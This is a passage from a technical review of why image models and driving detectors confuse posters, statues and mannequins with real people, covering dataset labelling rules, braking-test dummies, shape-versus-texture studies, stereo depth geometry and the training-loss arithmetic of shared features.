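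Something similar had happened with the original labels of the Los Angeles frames. When Zhang and colleagues relabelled them, they let annotators watch the surrounding video before deciding whether something was a person. Video makes a statue easier to recognise because the statue never moves. But the label can then depend on information that most detectors at the time didn't get, because they worked from single frames. Waymo's rule has annotators decide from the camera image, which is closer to what those detectors received.

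The number of depictions in these collections is unknown. CityPersons has 13,172 ignore regions for 35,016 people, or about 2.6 regions per image, but that total doesn't separate posters from areas ignored for other reasons. The overview of EuroCity Persons gives totals for pedestrians, riders and ignore regions, of which there are more than 95,000, but not for the depiction class. Without these counts, it is hard to judge how much a detector could have learned about depictions from either collection. For example, if training treated only fifty posters as background, they would have little effect compared with the roughly 110,000 pedestrians in the daytime training images of EuroCity Persons.

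The quality checks have the same gap. Braun and colleagues found that 230 of the detector's supposed false positives were pedestrians the annotators had missed. Adding an estimate for people missed by both the detector and the annotators brought the total to 329, or 0.7% of about 48,000. They checked the labels for people carefully, but they report no equivalent figure for posters and reflections.

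Vats and colleagues found that Waymo's published outlines of pedestrians often break Waymo's own rules. They show two images of the same scene, taken moments apart, where the annotators followed a rule in the first image but broke it in the second. Judging by their numbering, the rule was that small items such as a handbag or an umbrella belong to the pedestrian. This example doesn't show that annotators outlined mannequins. For their tests, Vats and colleagues selected by hand 101 images that followed every rule, but they didn't report how many images they had rejected or for which violations.

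Those tests also show that giving a model written rules doesn't ensure that it follows them. The researchers gave models either the single word for the class or Waymo's full instructions, then measured how well their outlines overlapped with the correct ones, on a scale where 100 is perfect. Grounded SAM, a model built for short phrases, fell from 75 with the single word to 20 with the full instructions. Gemini 2.5 rose only from 68 to 69, although the full instructions contained all the exceptions, and scored 71 with a condensed version. The scores cover all the rules together, so they don't measure how often either model outlined a mannequin.

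A detector trained on labels receives only the boxes, not the rule the annotators followed. A missing box around a figure has many possible explanations, including that the figure was too small or that an annotator overlooked it. Only tests on the detector can show which of these it has learned.

### Dummies in braking tests

Engineers test automatic braking with dummies because they can't drive at real people. *Active Safety Pedestrian Test Mannequin Recommendation* (2023), a recommended practice from the standards body SAE International, specifies one adult dummy and one child dummy. They should be "representative of real pedestrians to the sensors" of the car, which in this version means cameras, lidar and radar in the 76 to 78 GHz band. The document doesn't set a pass mark for braking.

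A good test mannequin is a solid likeness made to cause depiction confusion. The better it meets the specification, the harder it is for the car's sensors to tell it from a person. A car that recognized it as a mannequin and ignored it would drive into it and fail the test.

To do well in a braking test, a carmaker needs its detector to treat the mannequin as a person, which conflicts with the label rules for driving data. Annotators who followed Waymo's rule on footage of the test would draw no box around the mannequin, and a detector trained on that footage would become more likely to treat it as background. Under the CityPersons rule, they would mark the mannequin as an area to ignore.

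*Zeus* (Burnett, Qian and colleagues, 2020) describes how a University of Toronto student team trained its self-driving car to detect dummies. The team won the second year of a contest for self-driving cars, held in 2019 at a mock town in Michigan. In one part of the contest, the cars had to stop for dummies standing beside crossings and let them cross. The team bought a replica of the dummy, set it up on private roads at the university, and added more than 2,000 images of it to the training data "to ensure that this object would be detected".

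The team had good reasons to do this. Its detector had to find the dummy in the camera image before the software used lidar to measure the distance, and the car's separate emergency braking was not in use at the contest. If the detector missed the dummy, the software would not make the car wait for it. The whole collection contained about 15,000 images of pedestrians and cars, so the dummy images made up at least 13% of it if they were included.

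The detector presumably learned to report the dummy as a pedestrian, so the team deliberately trained the error that the CityPersons and Waymo rules are meant to keep out of the labels. The contest had no reason to test the detector on shop-window mannequins, so it is hard to tell how the training affected its performance on them. The extra images also made success with the dummy weaker evidence that the detector could detect people, since it could have learned the features of one particular dummy. The same problem could arise in any braking test that uses a standard mannequin manufacturers can buy in advance.

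The conflict is less severe when a test puts the mannequin on the road, because a car has to brake for any solid obstacle there. The car can pass the test without identifying the obstacle and still drive past mannequins in shop windows without slowing down. The label matters more when the figure is at the kerb, because the car has to predict whether it will move into the road, as a mannequin on a moving platform does.

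Braking tests also reward a car for braking too readily if it should brake for every dummy in them. A car that stopped for every human shape, including those on posters, would pass. Adding runs past a poster or a shop window, with braking counted as a failure, would reveal this. In 2018, Braun and colleagues, three of whom worked at the carmaker Daimler, described priorities for driver assistance that would favour such runs. They considered it acceptable for a system to detect about 90% of pedestrians "as long as the false alarm rate is essentially zero". This is almost the reverse of the "better safe than sorry" policy that Nassi and colleagues attributed to Tesla, and it makes sense only because a driver is there to brake for the other 10%.

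In the student contest, the car was supposed to drive on if a pedestrian at a crossing stood still for more than five seconds. This rule got around part of the problem, because a car following it doesn't have to distinguish a person from a dummy or a statue. It would stop for five seconds at the bronze rider and then continue, although on a fast road the stop could cause a crash.

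## Experiments on the features that models learn

Training labels mark which images contain a horse, but not which features to recognise it by. A model can use any feature that helps it predict the labels, such as the outline, the legs, the coat or the grass underneath. A bronze horse has the outline and the legs but no coat, and it usually stands on stone, so whether a model labels it "horse" depends on which features the model learned to use. Most experiments on this question compare shape with texture, meaning the fine, repeating pattern of a surface such as fur or brick.

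### A cat with elephant skin

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues tested convolutional neural networks (CNNs), the standard image classifiers of the time. A CNN passes small filters over an image and combines their responses layer by layer. Many researchers assumed that the later layers assemble edges into parts and parts into whole objects.

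BagNet-9, a CNN that collects evidence only from patches of 9 by 9 pixels, had the right label among its top five answers for 70% of ImageNet photographs. ResNet-50, a widely used CNN without this limit, did so for 93%. A patch that small can show fur but not the outline of a cat, so a network can classify most ImageNet photographs correctly by this measure without learning whole shapes.

To find out what ordinary CNNs rely on, the researchers made images whose shape and texture came from different categories. They used style transfer, which adjusts an image until its larger structures match one picture and its surface statistics match another. The surface statistics are sums of the form

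$$G_{ij} = \sum_x F_i(x)\,F_j(x)$$

where $F_i(x)$ is the response of feature $i$ at position $x$. Because the sum covers all positions, it records which features occur together but not where. In one result, a cat's outline had the skin of an elephant, and ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 64%.

The full test had 1,280 such images in 16 categories. People saw each image for 0.3 seconds and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The score, called shape bias, counts only the answers that match either the shape ($n_s$) or the texture ($n_t$):

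$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}$$

People scored 96%. AlexNet, the oldest of the four CNNs, scored 43%, GoogLeNet 31%, ResNet-50 22% and VGG-16 17%.

Geirhos and colleagues then repainted every ImageNet training photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the category. A ResNet-50 trained on these images scored 81%. The ordinary ResNet-50 therefore scored low because of its training images, not because its design could not use shape.

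This training may make a network worse at telling depictions from real things. A repainted photograph of a lemur kept the label "lemur", so the network learned to ignore the kind of surface difference that separates a painted lemur from a living one. When the researchers used both original and repainted photographs to train the base of an object detector, its score on ordinary photographs rose from 70.7 to 75.1. That score doesn't measure whether the detector also became more likely to draw boxes around pictures of things.

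### Glass otters and rearranged outlines

In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) tested AlexNet and VGG-19 on photographs of 20 glass figurines, half of them animals and half manufactured objects. People name all of them easily, but neither network's first answer was right for any of the 20. VGG-19 labelled an otter "oxygen mask" and a polar bear "can opener", and its top five answers for a peacock included "water jug".

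This error is a cross-depiction failure rather than depiction confusion. The label "water jug" at least fits the material. A car using such a network would probably not brake for a glass pedestrian, but only because the network would not recognize that the figure represents a person.

Shown a glass grand piano, VGG-19 ranked "grand piano" second, at 21%, behind "radio telescope" at 53%. The researchers then tried five more glass pianos, and the network recognized none of them. All six had much the same overall shape, so the network had probably responded to some smaller detail of the first piano.

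The glass might have kept the networks from using shape, so Baker and colleagues also tested them on 40 outline drawings, which have no surface pattern. Again, every first answer was wrong. "Envelope" was VGG-19's first or second answer for 14 of the drawings, perhaps because a white envelope with black writing also has thin dark lines on white.

Texture didn't reliably predict VGG-19's answers either. When the researchers filled 40 silhouettes with the texture of a different object, such as a teapot with the surface of a golf ball, the network's first answer matched the shape five times and the texture four times. It gave the texture label a higher probability than the shape label in 23 of the 40 images, not far from half. *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, a follow-up by the same group, summarises this test as showing that networks classify by texture,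 which is a stronger claim than the counts support.

The average combines very different results for manufactured objects and animals. The shape label scored higher than the texture label for 14 of 20 manufactured objects but only 3 of 20 animals. Baker and colleagues suggest that this is because a sofa can have any upholstery, while a leopard's fur varies little and animals change their outline whenever they move. If so, a network of this kind would recognise a bronze cannon more easily than a bronze horse.

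In the last experiment, the researchers took silhouettes that the networks had classified correctly and rearranged the parts, which destroyed the overall shape but kept many pieces of contour. People's accuracy dropped to 28%, while the networks gave the same labels as before. When the researchers changed small details of the contour instead, the networks failed and people had no difficulty. The networks had apparently used local shape, such as the curve of a handle, rather than the overall shape.

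A network that depends on local contours might label a realistic bronze statue of a horse "horse" but fail to recognize a glass ornament of one. Both have the overall shape of a horse, but the bronze closely copies the ears, muzzle and hooves, while the ornament simplifies them.

### Disputes over the texture score

The claim that CNNs are biased towards texture held for several years before newer work challenged it. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) object that style transfer adds colours and bits of contour from the "texture" picture to the mixed images, along with its texture. It also covers the background with the texture, so the network receives texture evidence from the whole image but shape evidence from only part of it. Human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have drawn their attention to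 shape.

*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) supports the objection about backgrounds. When the foreign texture covered only the object, ordinary networks' shape scores rose about as much as they had after training on repainted photographs. Part of the jump from 22% to 81% may therefore come from ignoring backgrounds. In a photograph of a bronze horse statue, the bronze covers the horse but not the background, so the original images probably overstate how often the statue's surface would determine the label.

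Burgert and colleagues tested how much models rely on each property of a photograph by damaging one property at a time and recording how much accuracy each model kept. Cutting the image into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffling the tiles disrupts the overall shape, but a tile may still contain a whole head. A 6-by-6 grid breaks up the head too. To reduce texture, they used a smoothing filter that preserves strong edges.

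| | 3×3 tiles shuffled | 6×6 tiles shuffled | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The basic ResNet-50's performance fell most with the loss of local shape, which agrees with Baker and colleagues' last experiment. With better training, the same architecture retained more than twice as much of its performance, but EfficientNet remained sensitive to the loss.

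The table's comparison of texture and shape is less even than it looks. When the researchers measured these effects on other photographs, nearly the same smoothing left about 52% of the texture, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left only 18% of the shape. The basic ResNet-50 may have kept 80% of its accuracy partly because about half the texture remained. Most of the test images were also ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with the greatest confidence. The results are good evidence that the models depend on local shape, but weaker evidence that texture matters little.

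Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that people often can't recognise the textures in the mixed images. Their participants' answers for texture agreed at only 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They also point out that the shape score doesn't measure how much a model recognises. A model that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right has the same score, 80%, as one that gets 80% and 20% right.

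The length of the label list also affects the results. When networks could use all their labels, an average of 4% of answers across many CNNs matched the shape and 21% matched the texture. With a short list of categories, the averages were 20% and 30%. These averages imply a shape score of 16% with the full list and 40% with the short one. This dependence on the list is a sound objection to the method, but it doesn't support the case against texture bias, because the networks look more dependent on texture with the full list.

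Kim and colleagues' replacement test shows shape and texture in separate images. It uses ten categories that people recognize by shape, such as clocks and hourglasses, and ten that they recognize by texture, such as strawberries and brain coral. A model earns 1 point if it ranks the correct label first, 1/2 if second and 1/100 if hundredth. ResNet-50 earned 49% of its points from texture, compared with a texture score of 77% on the older images.

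The two results needn't contradict each other. The new test measures whether a network can use each property when nothing competes with it, and its result depends on which twenty categories the researchers chose. A bronze horse presents a horse's shape and a metal surface at once, and the older test, despite its faults, is closer to that situation.

### Shape in newer models

Vision-language models answer by shape more often than the early CNNs did. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) gave a range of these models the mixed images and a list of the 16 categories to choose from. Their shape scores ran from 53% to 74%, while CLIP alone scored about 60%. Prompts that asked for shape or texture moved the score as low as 49% and as high as 72%, and it was often easier to steer a model towards texture than towards shape. The wording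 of the question therefore affects which image features determine the label.

These models date from 2023 and 2024, and the score has the weaknesses described above. But other methods support the same conclusion. In the table, CLIP comes closest to people. Kim and colleagues found a preference for shape in all three versions of OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, and in DINOv2, which learned from images without text.

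Training on text may partly explain why some models rely more on shape than texture. Someone who captions a picture of a horse writes "horse" whether its coat is brown, white or painted, so the word matches the shape more consistently than any one colour or texture. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found that image classifiers trained with guidance from language shifted from texture towards shape on a small image collection. Text can't be the whole explanation, though, because DINOv2 was trained without it and also favours shape. Learning to generate images also seems to help. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026), generative models relied on shape much more than traditional CNNs did.

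Newer designs rely more on shape, but they still don't handle every overall shape well. Peng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Machines Really See Objects in Images?*, trained ResNets and vision transformers, the design behind most versions of CLIP, to tell a complete square outline from one with a single wrong pixel, against a background of random black and white dots. Both did no better than chance once the images were large enough. One wrong pixel among thousands of random ones is a much smaller difference than the one between a horse and a cow, so the result is weak evidence about objects in photographs.

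### What shape and surface predict for a likeness

If a model relies on texture, it should miss the bronze horse, and if it relies on shape, it should label it "horse". To see what this implies, suppose a model's score for "horse" adds up evidence from shape ($s$) and from surface ($t$):

$$z = a\,s + b\,t$$

A live horse has both the shape and the texture of a horse ($s = t = 1$), and a bronze one has only the shape ($s = 1$, $t = 0$). One model gives shape a weight of $a = 2$ and texture a weight of $b = 6$, and another uses $a = 6$ and $b = 2$. Both give the live horse a score of 8, so tests on photographs of live horses would never reveal the difference. The bronze gets 2 from the first model and 6 from the second, so with a cut-off at 5 only the second model labels it "horse".

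The bronze passes a cut-off $c$ when $a \geq c$. If "horse" is the only output, a higher $a$ turns cross-depiction failure into depiction confusion, and no cut-off avoids both.

This trade-off only exists for likenesses whose surface differs from the original's:

| What is in front of the camera | Shape | Surface | Model that relies on surface | Model that relies on shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour photograph of a van on a billboard | Kept | Kept | "Van" | "Van" |
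| Mannequin in real clothes | Kept | Mostly kept | Probably "person" | "Person" |
| Bronze horse | Kept | Replaced | Something else | "Horse" |
| Outline drawing of a horse | Kept | Missing | Something else | "Horse" |
| Sofa with a zebra pattern | Replaced | Kept | Perhaps "zebra" | "Sofa" |

ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 81% for a plain patch of elephant skin. A model that relies on surface texture still confuses things, but the things it confuses are those with similar surfaces.

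Almost all the reported incidents with cars belong in the first row. The van over the expressway and the film actors on the bus had the right outlines and about the right colours and surface detail, so they would probably have misled either kind of model. The dispute over shape and texture is therefore more useful for predicting how a model will label statues and drawings than for explaining why cars brake for advertisements.

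People can rely on shape without confusing a depiction with the thing it depicts. They called the cat with elephant skin a cat in nearly every recognisable case, but they could give only one answer, so they may still have noticed the skin.

### Recognition across photographs and artwork

Studies of artwork test how well models recognize objects when the style changes. Cai and colleagues collected images of 50 kinds of object, about half of them photographs and half drawings, paintings and other artwork. They trained classifiers on 30 images of each kind and tested them on the rest. One classifier used features from a CNN. Another represented each object as a graph of eight parts, with weights for how consistent the distances between the parts are.

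| Classifier | Training images | Correct on photographs | Correct on artwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | Photographs | 97% | 73% |
| CNN | Both | 96% | 87% |
| CNN | Artwork | 91% | 89% |
| Graph of parts | Photographs | 85% | 83% |
| Graph of parts | Both | 90% | 89% |

The CNN trained on photographs lost 24 points on artwork, an example of cross-depiction failure, while the graph model lost only two. This fits the idea that the arrangement of an object's parts stays the same when a painter changes its surface appearance.

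"Horse" is the correct answer here for a child's drawing of a horse, as it is under ImageNet's label rule, so the score can't distinguish mistaking a drawing for a real horse from classing both as "horse". If the answers controlled a machine that should respond only to real objects, the CNN's 73% would be closer to an error rate, and the graph of parts, with 83%, would be worse than the CNN.

The second row shows that including artwork in the training set raised the CNN's accuracy by 14 points on artwork and lowered it by one point on photographs. A developer who checked only accuracy on photographs would hardly notice that the model had become much more likely to label drawings as the things they depict.

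Training a detector on artwork can make it better at finding people in art. Cai and colleagues tested R-CNN, an early detector based on a CNN, on images in 43 styles. Its average precision, a score that falls when the detector misses people or draws false boxes, was 26% after training on photographs and 40% after further training on artwork. If the detector were used in a car, the additional boxes on painted figures would be false positives.

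Boulton and Hall (2019), in *Artistic Domain Generalisation Methods are Limited by their Deep Representations*, tested AlexNet on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. They trained the network on three of the styles and tested it on the fourth. It classified 88% of photographs correctly, 66% of cartoons, 61% of paintings and 56% of sketches. Photographs had an advantage because the network had already learned from ImageNet's photographs.

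Two elaborate training methods designed for unseen styles raised average accuracy over the four styles from about 68% to between 70% and 73%. Boulton and Hall reached 70% by setting the weights of AlexNet's last layer at random and keeping them fixed while the rest of the network trained. They conclude that the features limit accuracy because they depend too much on texture, and that how the last layer compares them is not the problem. The experiment shows that the elaborate methods add little. But it didn't vary how much the features depend on texture, so the evidence for that explanation comes mostly from other work.

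AlexNet scored 56% on sketches but failed completely on Baker and colleagues' 40 outlines. This is partly because the PACS network had trained on cartoons and paintings. The label list probably matters too. ImageNet has a thousand labels, including "envelope" and "corkscrew", while PACS has only a few, so a vague resemblance to a horse may be enough for the PACS network to choose "horse".

### Distances between styles

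Cai and colleagues explain the drop on artwork by the distances between images. Let $x_P$ be a photograph and $x_A$ an artwork of the same kind of object, and let $y_P$ be a photograph of a different kind. The researchers expected style to separate images more than content does:

$$d(x_P, x_A) > d(x_P, y_P)$$

For example, a photographed horse should be further from a painted horse than from a photographed Eiffel Tower. In a test on the average image of each category in each style, 67% of such comparisons came out as expected.

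Two-thirds is a modest majority, since about half the comparisons would come out this way by chance if neither style nor content affected the distances. The researchers also calculated the distances from raw pixels, reduced to four numbers per image, rather than from a trained model's features. Two photographs of horses can differ greatly in their pixels if one horse is on the left and the other on the right, so shared content could do little to reduce the distance between images. The result shows that photographs and artwork look different in broad terms, but not that a CNN's features separate them in the same way.

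According to the same analysis, artworks vary about a thousand times as much as photographs, but in the printed figures the photographs vary more. Either the figures or the conclusion is reversed, so this comparison can't support the explanation.

If the distances between styles are as large as Cai and colleagues think, they could help prevent depiction confusion. A gap between painted and photographed horses makes it harder for a model to recognise both as horses, but easier to tell them apart. Closing the gap, for example by training on repainted photographs, improves recognition but may remove that distinction. The gap would be smaller for a bronze horse in a city square, because the image is an ordinary photograph in which only the surface of one object differs.

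### Shape labels and surface information in the same model

A model can rely on shape to label an image and still represent texture. Gavrikov and colleagues conclude that the image components of vision-language models contain both shape and texture cues, and that the language component tends to suppress one of them when it produces an answer. A model that captions a bronze statue of a horse as simply "a horse" may therefore still have image features that indicate bronze.

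CLIP models provide some evidence that a model can rely on shape and still represent the difference between a real object and a look-alike. Kim and colleagues found a bias toward shape in OpenCLIP's ViT-B/32, and Cohen and colleagues found a direction in the embeddings of a CLIP model of the same size that separates real objects from look-alikes. The two models may have learned from different images, so these findings don't demonstrate both properties in a single model.

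A more direct test would compare the ordinary ResNet-50 with the one trained on repainted photographs. Researchers could train the same simple classifier on each network's features to separate live horses from bronze ones, with similar backgrounds for both. If the classifier did clearly worse on the second network's features, learning to tolerate changes in style would have removed information about the horse's material. If it did equally well on both, the second network's features would still contain that information, and the confusion would come from the single label.

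## What a single image and a training objective can settle

A network can distinguish a live horse from a depiction of one only if the two produce different images, and sometimes they don't. Even when the images differ, training may do little to make the network use the difference. We can roughly estimate the size of both problems with simple arithmetic.

### A flat picture from one viewpoint

A camera records the direction light comes from but not how far it has travelled. In the simplest model of a camera, a point $X$ metres to the right of the lens, $Y$ metres above it and $Z$ metres ahead appears in the image at

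$$u = f\,\frac{X}{Z}, \qquad v = f\,\frac{Y}{Z}$$

where $f$ is the focal length in pixels. Doubling $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ leaves $u$ and $v$ unchanged. A painter could therefore move every visible point of a pedestrian along its line of sight onto a board, give each spot the right colour and brightness, and produce the same image. No model could tell the board from the pedestrian by that image, because its input would be identical.

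Posters rarely look exactly like the real thing. A picture matches the three-dimensional scene it depicts from only one position, and most posters have a visible edge or lighting that doesn't match their surroundings. A single image therefore often contains evidence that a picture is flat, but this isn't guaranteed.

For *The 3D Mirage*, Nguyen, Xu and Huang (2025) collected 468 photographs of street art, murals and advertisements that look three-dimensional. They tested models that estimate depth from a single image, and all of them predicted solid structure on flat surfaces. In one example, a model predicted that a patch of road was flat when given the whole street scene, but predicted obstacles there when the researchers cropped the image to the patch, removing the surrounding evidence that it was flat.

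The researchers then trained one of the models further on such pictures. On a separate collection, its error fell by about 70%, to the level of some two-camera systems. The comparison favours the single-image model a little, because the scoring used the true depths to correct its overall scale. The model still put pairs of points in ordinary photographs in the right order of distance 96% of the time, so it hadn't simply learned to flatten everything. An improvement this large suggests that the images contained usable cues.

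Shading and shadows help less than one might expect. Belhumeur, Kriegman and Yuille, in *The Bas-Relief Ambiguity*, considered a matte surface with depth $h(x,y)$, seen from far enough away that perspective is negligible. They compared it with a flattened or stretched version

$$\bar{h}(x,y) = \lambda\,h(x,y) + \mu x + \nu y, \qquad \lambda \neq 0$$

For every distant light on a statue of a rider, another light can give a shallow relief of the same rider exactly the same image from the front, shadows included, as long as the lightness of the relief's material differs from the statue's in the right way. The relief can therefore look like a full statue from the front, even as the sun crosses the sky.

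A flat picture has $\lambda = 0$, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Its painted shadows stay where they are when the light moves, so changing the light can reveal a poster as a depiction more easily than it can a relief a few centimetres deep. Daylight changes little in the two or three seconds a car spends approaching, though the car's own headlights do change the lighting.

Under the same assumptions, a small movement doesn't reveal the depth of a relief either, unless the viewer knows how large the movement was. Belhumeur and colleagues show nearly identical images of a flattened head turned by 7 degrees, a normal head turned by 5 degrees and an elongated head turned by 3.5 degrees. Two cameras on a car avoid this problem because calibration supplies their relative position.

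### The same picture from two viewpoints

Suppose a flat picture lies on the plane $n \cdot P = D$, where $P$ is a point's position relative to the first camera, $n$ is the direction the plane faces and $D$ is its distance. The second camera has a different orientation $R$ and position $t$, so the same point has the position $P' = RP + t$ relative to it. Since $n \cdot P / D = 1$ everywhere on the picture,

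$$P' = \left(R + \frac{t\,n^{\top}}{D}\right) P$$

Because a printed picture is flat, a single matrix maps every point on it from one view to the other. Four matched points, no three of them on a line, determine this mapping, and any further points can be used to check it. The further points on a poster land where the mapping predicts, but some of those on a person do not, because features such as the nose and ears are at different depths.

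The mapping is simpler for two identical cameras side by side that face the same way. A point then shifts only sideways between the images, by an amount called the disparity:

$$\delta = \frac{fB}{Z}$$

Here $B$ is the distance between the cameras. *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a plane in space remains a plane when disparity replaces depth. A poster facing the cameras has the same disparity everywhere, while the disparity of an angled poster changes steadily from one side to the other.

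With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and cameras 0.3 metres apart, the front of a body 10 metres away has a disparity of $300/10 = 30$ pixels. If the body is 0.3 metres deep, its back has a disparity of $300/10.3 \approx 29.13$ pixels. Telling the body from a poster by disparity therefore requires detecting a difference of 0.87 pixel.

| Distance | Disparity of the front | Difference between front and back |
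|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 60 pixels | 3.40 pixels |
| 10 m | 30 pixels | 0.87 pixel |
| 20 m | 15 pixels | 0.22 pixel |
| 40 m | 7.5 pixels | 0.06 pixel |

The difference shrinks with the square of the distance, because it is approximately $fB\,\Delta / Z^2$ for a body of depth $\Delta$.

Whether a car can measure such differences depends on its matching errors. In *Stereoscopic Methods for High-Performance Object Detection and Distance Estimation*, Pinggera (2018) compared methods on objects 50 to 160 metres away, using a long-range radar as the reference. The best method had an error spread of less than a tenth of a pixel. That figure is for a single distance per object, which combines many measurements. Testing whether an object is flat requires separate values for its front and back.

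If each value had an independent error of 0.1 pixel, their difference would have an error of 0.14 pixel. The difference of 0.87 pixel at 10 metres is six times that error, but the difference of 0.06 pixel at 40 metres is less than half of it. If the difference must be at least twice its error, the test works only up to about 18 metres. At 50 km/h, a car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs 12 metres to stop, plus the distance it covers before braking, so the test might just work in town. At 100 km/h, braking alone takes 48 metres, so the test would come too late on an expressway.

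Better equipment extends the range slowly. Doubling the distance between the cameras doubles every disparity but raises the limit only from 18 to about 25 metres. According to Pinggera, an error in the angle at which the cameras converge adds the same amount to every disparity, so it wouldn't affect the difference between front and back. An error in their relative tilt up or down is more harmful because it can increase the scatter.

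Yao and colleagues measured the disparity errors that current models make on real painted, printed and displayed pictures, mostly indoors and at short range. Five methods that match two views had average errors of 1.6 to 2.4 pixels, compared with 4.4 to 21 pixels for models that use one image. The two-view methods did better, as expected from the geometry, but even their errors exceed 0.87 pixel. The cameras and distances were different from a car's, so the figures don't transfer directly.

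DUSt3R and VGGT, two large models that accept several views, had errors above 6 pixels. Yao and colleagues conclude that these models rely too heavily on cues from a single image. But part of the error may come from misjudging the overall scale, since correcting the scale of DepthPro, a single-image model, reduced its error from 12.3 to 4.4 pixels. If the researchers are right, adding a second camera isn't enough unless the model also compares the views.

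### Pictures on the road and cameras in motion

A picture on the road surface is much easier to detect than one on an upright board. Suppose the stereo cameras are 1.5 metres above the road and a real pedestrian stands 10 metres away. A point on the pedestrian's body one metre above the ground has a disparity of 30 pixels. If the pedestrian is only a projection onto the road that looks upright, the light at that point in the image comes from a patch of road 30 metres ahead, which has a disparity of 10 pixels. The difference is 20 pixels, and it is still 5 pixels for a figure that appears to stand 40 metres away.

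So two such cameras could have identified a projected pedestrian, like the one that made a Tesla brake, as an image well before they could do the same for a person on a bus advert. Rober's painted wall would also be easy to identify, because at 40 metres it has a disparity of 7.5 pixels even where it shows the far end of the road, which should have a disparity close to zero.

A single camera on a moving car also gets a second view, but driving forward does little to help distinguish a solid body from a flat picture. Suppose a body is 40 metres ahead and one metre to the side of the camera's path. After the car has driven 10 metres, a point 0.3 metres behind the front of the body appears only 0.08 pixel from where it would if the body were a flat picture. For a point directly ahead, where an obstacle matters most, the difference is zero.

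Flatness doesn't prove that something is a picture, either. From directly behind, a parked van shows little except its rear doors, which are nearly flat. A self-driving car that ignored every flat surface would ignore the van.

### Statues and mannequins pass the depth test

An accurate life-size statue has the same depth as a person, so no number of viewpoints will distinguish the two by shape. Knowing the distance does reveal size, because a figure $k$ pixels high at distance $Z$ has a true height of $kZ/f$. With the cameras above, a figure 170 pixels high is 1.7 metres tall at 10 metres and 34 centimetres tall at 2 metres. Height can therefore rule out dolls and figurines, but not mannequins.

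The remaining cues for telling a statue from a person are material, stillness, heat and setting, but living people can be exceptions to all four. Someone waiting for a bus may stand still for longer than a self-driving car has to observe them, and people sometimes sit on plinths. Measuring heat requires a thermal camera, and bronze in the sun can be as warm as skin.

Several weak cues can together make a statue more likely than a person, even when statues are rare. Suppose that 49 of every 50 human figures are living people and the other is a statue, and that a metallic surface, stillness and a plinth are each five times as likely with a statue as with a person. If the cues are independent, all three together are $5^3 = 125$ times as likely with a statue. Combined with the starting odds of 49 to one in favour of a person, this gives a 72% chance of a statue and a 28% chance of a person. A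 car that brakes whenever the chance of a person exceeds 0.1% would still brake.

Assuming that the cues are independent is also optimistic. A street performer posing as a statue wears metallic paint, stands still and often uses a plinth, so all three cues fail together.

### Confidence when people and depictions share features

A model might have access to a useful cue and still not use it. To see why, suppose a training set contains $r$ real people and $d$ depictions of people, and annotators label a share $q$ of the depictions "person" and the rest as background. If the model uses only features that people and depictions share, it must give all of them the same confidence $p$. Under the standard loss function, the total loss for these figures is

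$$L(p) = -(r + qd)\ln p \;-\; (1-q)\,d\,\ln(1-p)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the confidence with the lowest loss:

$$p^{*} = \frac{r + qd}{r + d}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 980 real people and 20 depictions, and that annotators never label a depiction as a person, so $q = 0$. The best confidence is still 0.98, because the pushes on the score balance there. Each of the 980 people pushes it up in proportion to 0.02, each of the 20 depictions pushes it down in proportion to 0.98, and both totals are 19.6. The model therefore reports every depiction as a person with 98% confidence, even though all the labels are correct. Raising the cut-off wouldn't help, because the real people have the same score.

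The model can do better only by learning a feature that differs between people and depictions. With perfect separation the loss would be zero, so the most it can save per human-shaped example is the loss at $p^{*}$:

$$-0.98 \ln 0.98 - 0.02 \ln 0.02 \approx 0.10 \text{ nat}$$

A nat is the unit of loss when the loss is calculated with natural logarithms. For comparison, answering 0.5 every time would give a loss of 0.69 nats.

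| Depictions per 1,000 human shapes | Best shared confidence | Largest possible saving per shape |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.998 | 0.01 nat |
| 20 | 0.98 | 0.10 nat |
| 200 | 0.80 | 0.50 nat |

When the training data contains no depictions, learning to recognise them does not reduce the training loss. The same is true if annotators mark every depiction as an area to ignore.

It's hard to say whether 0.10 nat is too little to matter. A large network that already handles ordinary pedestrians well may have few bigger gains left, in which case it would probably learn the difference. A small network, or one whose training stops early, may gain more from learning about distant or partly hidden people. The formula gives the size of the gain but can't predict whether a given network will achieve it.

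The 0.98 is also an accurate probability on streets where 2% of human shapes are depictions. In a shopping street with as many posters and mannequins as pedestrians, the same model would still output 0.98 and be wrong about half the time. A test on images with the original proportions would not reveal the problem.

Training on captions may reward a model more for distinguishing depictions from the things they depict. People who caption a picture of a statue often use the word "statue", so representing the difference helps a model match images with text. This might explain why Cohen and colleagues could find a direction from real things to look-alikes in CLIP's embeddings, though nobody has tested that explanation.

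### Shortcut learning

Detecting people by features they share with posters of people resembles a wider class of failures. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions.

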